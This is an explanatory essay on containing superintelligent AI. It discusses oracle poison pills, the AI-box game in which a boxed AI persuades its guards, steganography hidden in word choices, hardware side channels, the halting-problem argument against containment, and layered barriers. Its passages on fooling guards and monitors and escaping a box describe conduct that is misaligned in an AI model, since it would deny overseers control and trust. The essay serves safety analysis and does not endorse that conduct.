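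An oracle allowed to design the molecule itself might find a cure that no chemist would have thought of, or a drug with a delayed effect that ordinary trials would miss. Armstrong calls such hidden flaws "poison pills" in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. Armstrong expects the three-answer version to make persuading someone much slower, but the oracle could still steer human development through its answers. A few hundred false "no"s about one line of research might end it.

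An AI could cause harm without plotting against people. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021), a survey of ideas for boxing AI, borrows an example from the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem. An AI changes a toothpaste recipe because it has calculated that the change will gradually lower human fertility and so solve the world's ecological problems. If the AI were boxed, the toothpaste company would make the change itself, on the AI's advice, and no alarm would go off.

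Armstrong suggests asking the oracle only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, so that they can check its answers. Testers would exhaustively check perhaps a thousand answers. They must choose these at random after the oracle has replied, because it might behave differently on a question it expected them to test. If all thousand are right, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the oracle's answers are wrong. But they would almost certainly miss a single deliberately harmful answer among a million.

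Armstrong would also ask the same question of several differently built oracles that can't communicate. A lie would then succeed only if all the oracles told the same one. This is a better defence against lies than against mistakes, since oracles that learned from the same data could all recommend the same faulty drug.

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a computer can verify a formal proof line by line, even if no person can follow it. Turchin thinks a very well isolated AI would be useful only for abstract mathematics. That could still be very valuable, but some mathematics is dangerous because it is correct, such as a method for breaking a common cipher.

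Turchin would also limit how often people use the AI. If each question carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the total risk is about 10% after 1,000 questions and 63% after 10,000. Turchin would therefore ask the AI once for a simpler program, such as one that searches for drugs, and let that program do the daily work. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's fixed programs follow the same logic. But this calculation treats all questions as equally risky. A request for a whole program is riskier than a yes/no question because it gives the AI thousands of lines, rather than one word, in which to hide something.

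### Persuading the guards

An AI in a perfectly secure box can still ask someone to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, tested this in the early 2000s in a role-playing game. He played the boxed AI and exchanged text messages with a volunteer who played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper only had to keep refusing and, by Armstrong's account, would earn $10 for doing so. In three out of five games, the gatekeeper let the AI out.

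According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, the result may have helped convince early AI safety researchers that confinement was a dead end. The result is very weak evidence for that. Even if the five volunteers had been a random sample, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The volunteers also knew that nothing real would escape. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can find out what worked or whether it would work again. On the other hand, an ASI might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

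The game was also easier for the AI than a real laboratory should be. Turchin points out that the gatekeepers knew the AI wanted to leave, which in a laboratory should be enough reason to switch it off. Turchin proposes letting only a group decide on a release, keeping the operators' personal details secret, delaying messages to give operators time to think, and having a simpler AI watch the operators for odd behaviour. Turchin compares the operators to airline pilots, who typically make several mistakes an hour but rarely crash, because a second pilot and other safeguards catch the errors.

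RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who proposed safeguards based on physics and computation, argue that an AI can't count on persuasion because any attempt may fail, and a failed attempt may expose the AI. They would require several people to authorise an action, or divide a secret among several people so that nobody can use it alone.

#### Three guards

Suppose an AI can be released only if three guards all agree, and each guard yields to any given attempt with probability 0.3.

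| Situation | Chance that the AI gets out |
|---|---|
| One attempt, guards decide independently | 2.7% |
| 100 attempts, guards decide independently | 94% |
| Repeated attempts, but each failure has a 50% chance of ending the run | 5% |
| One attempt, with an argument that sways all three alike | 30% |

The first figure is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3. The second is 1 − 0.973^100, because each attempt fails with probability 0.973. The third is the overall chance of success, *P*. The AI can succeed on its first attempt, or it can fail, survive with probability 0.5 and start again, so *P* = 0.027 + 0.973 × 0.5 × *P*, which gives 5.3%.

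A patient AI will probably get out if there is no alarm, but an alarm limits it to about two attempts on average. A laboratory should therefore make sure that guards report the requests they refuse and that somebody acts on the reports, which may matter more than hiring extra guards.

The bottom row is the most worrying. Three guards offer no more protection than one if the same argument works on all of them, and a good argument probably would. Armstrong imagines an oracle that offers a world without poverty, war or disease. The guards might be unable to tell whether the offer was honest, and generous people might find it the hardest to refuse. The guards' decisions would be more independent if they had different backgrounds and didn't consult one another, but nobody knows by how much.

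The RAND paper concludes that a chain of guards can reliably make the AI's chance of success "vanishingly small". The critic who wrote the commentary isn't sure this is true, but would be excited if it were. By the arithmetic above, it could be true if the AI gets few attempts and the guards judge independently of each other. Nobody has tested whether people would judge independently when facing a superhuman persuader.

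Wittkotter and Yampolskiy propose stopping ASIs from talking to people directly without supervision and routing any necessary conversation through monitored software, such as narrow AI bots. A bot that rewrote every message in flat language could remove flattery and emotional pressure, but it might not recognise a bribe and couldn't remove one without changing the message's content.

The people guarding an isolated AI are the best protected against its influence. Customers and voters have no second person checking their decisions, and they can act on an AI's suggestions without letting it out of isolation.

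### Channels that nobody has thought of

Even an accurate answer can carry a hidden message. Suppose a report has 20 places where either of two words would fit. An AI could use those choices to encode 20 bits, enough to select one of about a million messages. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's network watchdog should catch a strange data format but not a message hidden in ordinary sentences. Having a separate program reword every answer would destroy most codes of this kind, but not one that depended on which facts the AI chose to mention.

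A hidden message has no effect unless something reads it. If a laboratory ran only one AI, the reader might have to be a later copy that found the message in its training data. With many AIs, there are more possible readers, and OpenAI's agents were already leaving notes for one another in 2026. It is therefore useful to limit what an AI can read as well as what it can send.

Signals from the hardware are harder to rule out, because engineers can't test for a leak they haven't imagined. In 1943, a researcher at Bell Labs happened to notice that an encryption machine produced spikes on an oscilloscope in another part of the laboratory. The spikes revealed the message it was encrypting. The physics was already well known, but nobody had thought about its consequences for that machine. An ASI would probably find more oversights like this. Shielding is a good defence because it blocks a whole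 class of signals, so engineers don't have to list every way of producing them.

An ASI seems much more likely to get a signal out through an overlooked consequence of known physics than by discovering new laws of physics. Nobody can prove that the latter is impossible, but physicists have tested ordinary matter at ordinary temperatures extremely thoroughly, and an AI without a laboratory has little to experiment with except its own circuits.

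New physics may be a bigger problem for rules written into the AI's own software than for physical barriers, because a concrete wall keeps working whatever the AI believes about physics. Armstrong gives the example of an oracle that decides electrons "don't actually exist" and that restrictions defined in terms of them are therefore meaningless.

### Is containment mathematically impossible?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no computer program can contain a superintelligent machine, even in principle. They define containment as stopping the machine from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it would harm people, and letting it act otherwise.

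The argument rests on the halting problem, the question of whether a program with a given input will finish or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a perfect predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that used it to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite. The prediction would be wrong, so a perfect predictor can't exist.

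Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a harm checker exists that can take any program and input and always work out, in a finite time, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
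3. *T* itself can't hurt anybody, because the proof treats it as isolated from the outside world. The new program is therefore harmful if *T* finishes and harmless if *T* runs forever.
4. Give the new program to the harm checker. Its verdict also reveals whether *T* finishes. This works for every *T* and *I*, so the harm checker has solved the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no such checker can exist.

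For example, let *T* search for whole numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds any. The combined program is harmless, because there are no such numbers. But to establish that in 1990, the checker would have had to prove the theorem, which mathematicians had failed to do for three and a half centuries.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to an ASI by assuming that it can imitate any other program and can take at least one harmful action. A controller that stopped the ASI in exactly the harmful cases would need the checker that cannot exist.

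#### Safeguards that don't need to predict

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy reply that such proofs assume the protection is in the ASI's own code and depends on predicting the ASI's behaviour. In their view, the proofs don't apply to safeguards in the environment.

They are only partly right, because the harm checker in the proof is already a separate program that examines the AI from outside, so moving it onto a watchdog chip wouldn't help. The theorem is a problem only for safeguards that have to predict what the AI will do. Disconnecting a computer requires no such prediction, and neither does a switch that cuts the power every day at noon. These measures block harmless actions along with harmful ones, so they don't count as containment in Alfonseca and colleagues' sense, but the theorem gives no reason to think they would fail. Step 3 of the proof even relies on an isolated machine being harmless.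 The executable watchdog's list of hash codes also avoids the problem, because the watchdog checks only whether a file is the approved one, which any computer can do.

The same problem arises when people want useful output from the AI. Suppose the AI writes a program, and a filter must release it if and only if it is harmless. That filter would have to be a general harm checker, which is impossible. A related result, Rice's theorem, rules out a general test for any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For a drug or political advice, there isn't even a precise definition of "harmless" for a filter to apply.

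However, the theorem is about a checker that handles every possible program. A filter could instead release only the programs it can prove harmless and block all the others, including many safe ones. Engineers already use this approach, called formal verification, for restricted kinds of software in areas such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues object that the restrictions would rule out the problems for which people most want a superintelligence, such as epidemics and climate change. That may well be true, but it would make safe filters frustratingly strict rather than impossible.

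Real computers also have limited memory, whereas Turing's proof applies to machines with unlimited memory. In principle, a checker could wait until a program either stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself forever. But this is infeasible, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with "busy beavers". These are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop, and they run on Turing machines, the simple imaginary computers in Turing's proof. The best one then known with five states (internal settings) stopped after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled all the cases in 2024, more than 60 years after a mathematician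 first posed the problem. People can therefore answer particular cases of a question that has no general solution. But an ASI's program would be vastly larger, and the ASI could deliberately make its code hard to analyse.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people already run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and are confident enough in them for all practical purposes. But they doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what a superintelligence might do, not on their theorem. The theorem shows that no perfect filter exists and doesn't estimate how often a good one would fail.

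### Developers who don't isolate their AI

Isolating one laboratory's AI does not contain the AI built by another. Suppose ten developers each build an ASI. Nine isolate theirs and each have a 99% chance of containing it, while the tenth takes few precautions and has a 50% chance. The probability that at least one ASI escapes is 54%. Reducing the nine careful developers' failure rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers that probability only to 50%, whereas raising the tenth developer's chance of containment to 99% lowers it to about 10%.

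Isolation may also put careful developers at a disadvantage, because it makes an AI slower and more expensive to use. Turchin adds that a well-isolated AI can't gain a decisive lead over other AIs, so it can't stop a less careful project from getting ahead. Building the complete set of barriers could take hundreds or thousands of people several years and cost billions of dollars. Turchin therefore expects simpler, cheaper systems to spread further, even if they protect less. For example, a barrier that stops 90% of escapes would stop only 18% overall if 20% of developers adopted it, while one that stops 50% would stop 40% overall if 80% of developers adopted it.

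Hardening human systems is one answer, since it works no matter who built the AI. Turchin describes a similar idea, an "inverse containment system", which treats the whole outside world as the box. It would monitor computer networks for unusual activity and be able to switch off whole segments of the internet. But it would need to monitor almost everything, because someone could build a dangerous AI in secret.

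States could also threaten one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares this to nuclear deterrence. It expects that no country would dare to seize a monopoly on AI power, because its rivals would cripple the project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither of the two leading powers could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

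Isolation could make that last problem worse. A foreign spy looking at a shielded, disconnected laboratory with armed guards would struggle to tell whether its owners were being careful or preparing to dominate the world. Countries that wanted to show they were being careful would have to let inspectors in, which would weaken the secrecy that protects the model from theft.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty to avoid the race in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would halt dangerous advances until development could proceed safely, while people kept access to today's safe applications. Enforcement should be easier before an ASI exists than afterwards, because training a leading model takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide, whereas a finished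 model fits on a few disks. But a treaty would need support from governments that now see AI as a source of national power, and better algorithms might eventually make the large data centre unnecessary.

Turchin also mentions a suggestion to develop AI as a single international project, like the CERN physics laboratory. An elaborate box would make more sense for such a project, because its funders wouldn't be competing with other developers to finish first.

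### Many weak barriers

Since any one barrier can fail, Turchin would use as many as possible, arranged in levels like the safety systems of a nuclear power plant. The first of the four levels is a design that should make the AI fail safely. The second is monitoring, which should detect any sign that the AI is turning against its owners or improving itself without permission, and shut the AI down. The third is physical and software barriers around the AI, in case the monitoring fails. The fourth is measures for stopping an AI that has already escaped.

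Turchin lists about 30 measures and assumes that each has a 90% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 30 fail is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so together they would be slightly more reliable than a single measure that works 95% of the time.

Turchin reports an objection that Yudkowsky has raised against similar calculations on other subjects. An agent powerful enough to pass one barrier may be able to pass them all, and it may find a route that avoids most of them. If there is a 10% chance that the AI has this ability, the overall chance of failure rises from 4% to about 14%. Thirty more measures of the same kind would lower it only to about 10%, because they would not stop an AI that can get past all of them.

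Turchin credits layered safety with preventing any full-scale nuclear explosion at a nuclear power plant. At Chernobyl, however, the reactor had no containment building, some of the emergency equipment was off, and the emergency rods briefly made the reaction stronger. The disaster also began during a safety test, which suggests that rehearsing an AI escape could itself be dangerous.

Turchin doesn't expect the complete scheme to hold a superintelligence. It might contain an AI of roughly human ability, and would be most useful for stopping such an AI from making itself more capable. Turchin suggests that an AI equivalent to about ten people working together might be useful and manageable, but admits that the figure of ten is an intuition. An AI equivalent to more than 1,000 people could break most of the defences. Turchin gives physical boxing only about a 10% chance of stopping a hostile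 AI once the earlier levels have failed. An impressive box could also do harm by encouraging its owners to try more dangerous experiments.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) agrees with Bostrom that limiting what an AI can do is a temporary measure at best, and he thinks partial control is probably insufficient in most cases. For threats to humanity's existence, he writes, there is "no such thing as partial safety". A year later, Yampolskiy and Wittkotter proposed their imperfect but overlapping safeguards. The two positions are consistent if the safeguards are meant to gain time, which is also the reason Vermeer and Heitzenrater give for theirs.

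Partial isolation gains less time if the AI keeps improving. Suppose a set of barriers has a 5% chance of failing in its first year. If the AI and the risk stay the same, the barriers have a 77% chance of lasting five years. If the AI improves and the risk doubles every year, the chance is 8%. An extra layer that halved the risk in every year would raise that 8% to only 40%. Limiting the AI's abilities would therefore gain more time than the extra layer, but a developer in a race has the least reason to limit them.
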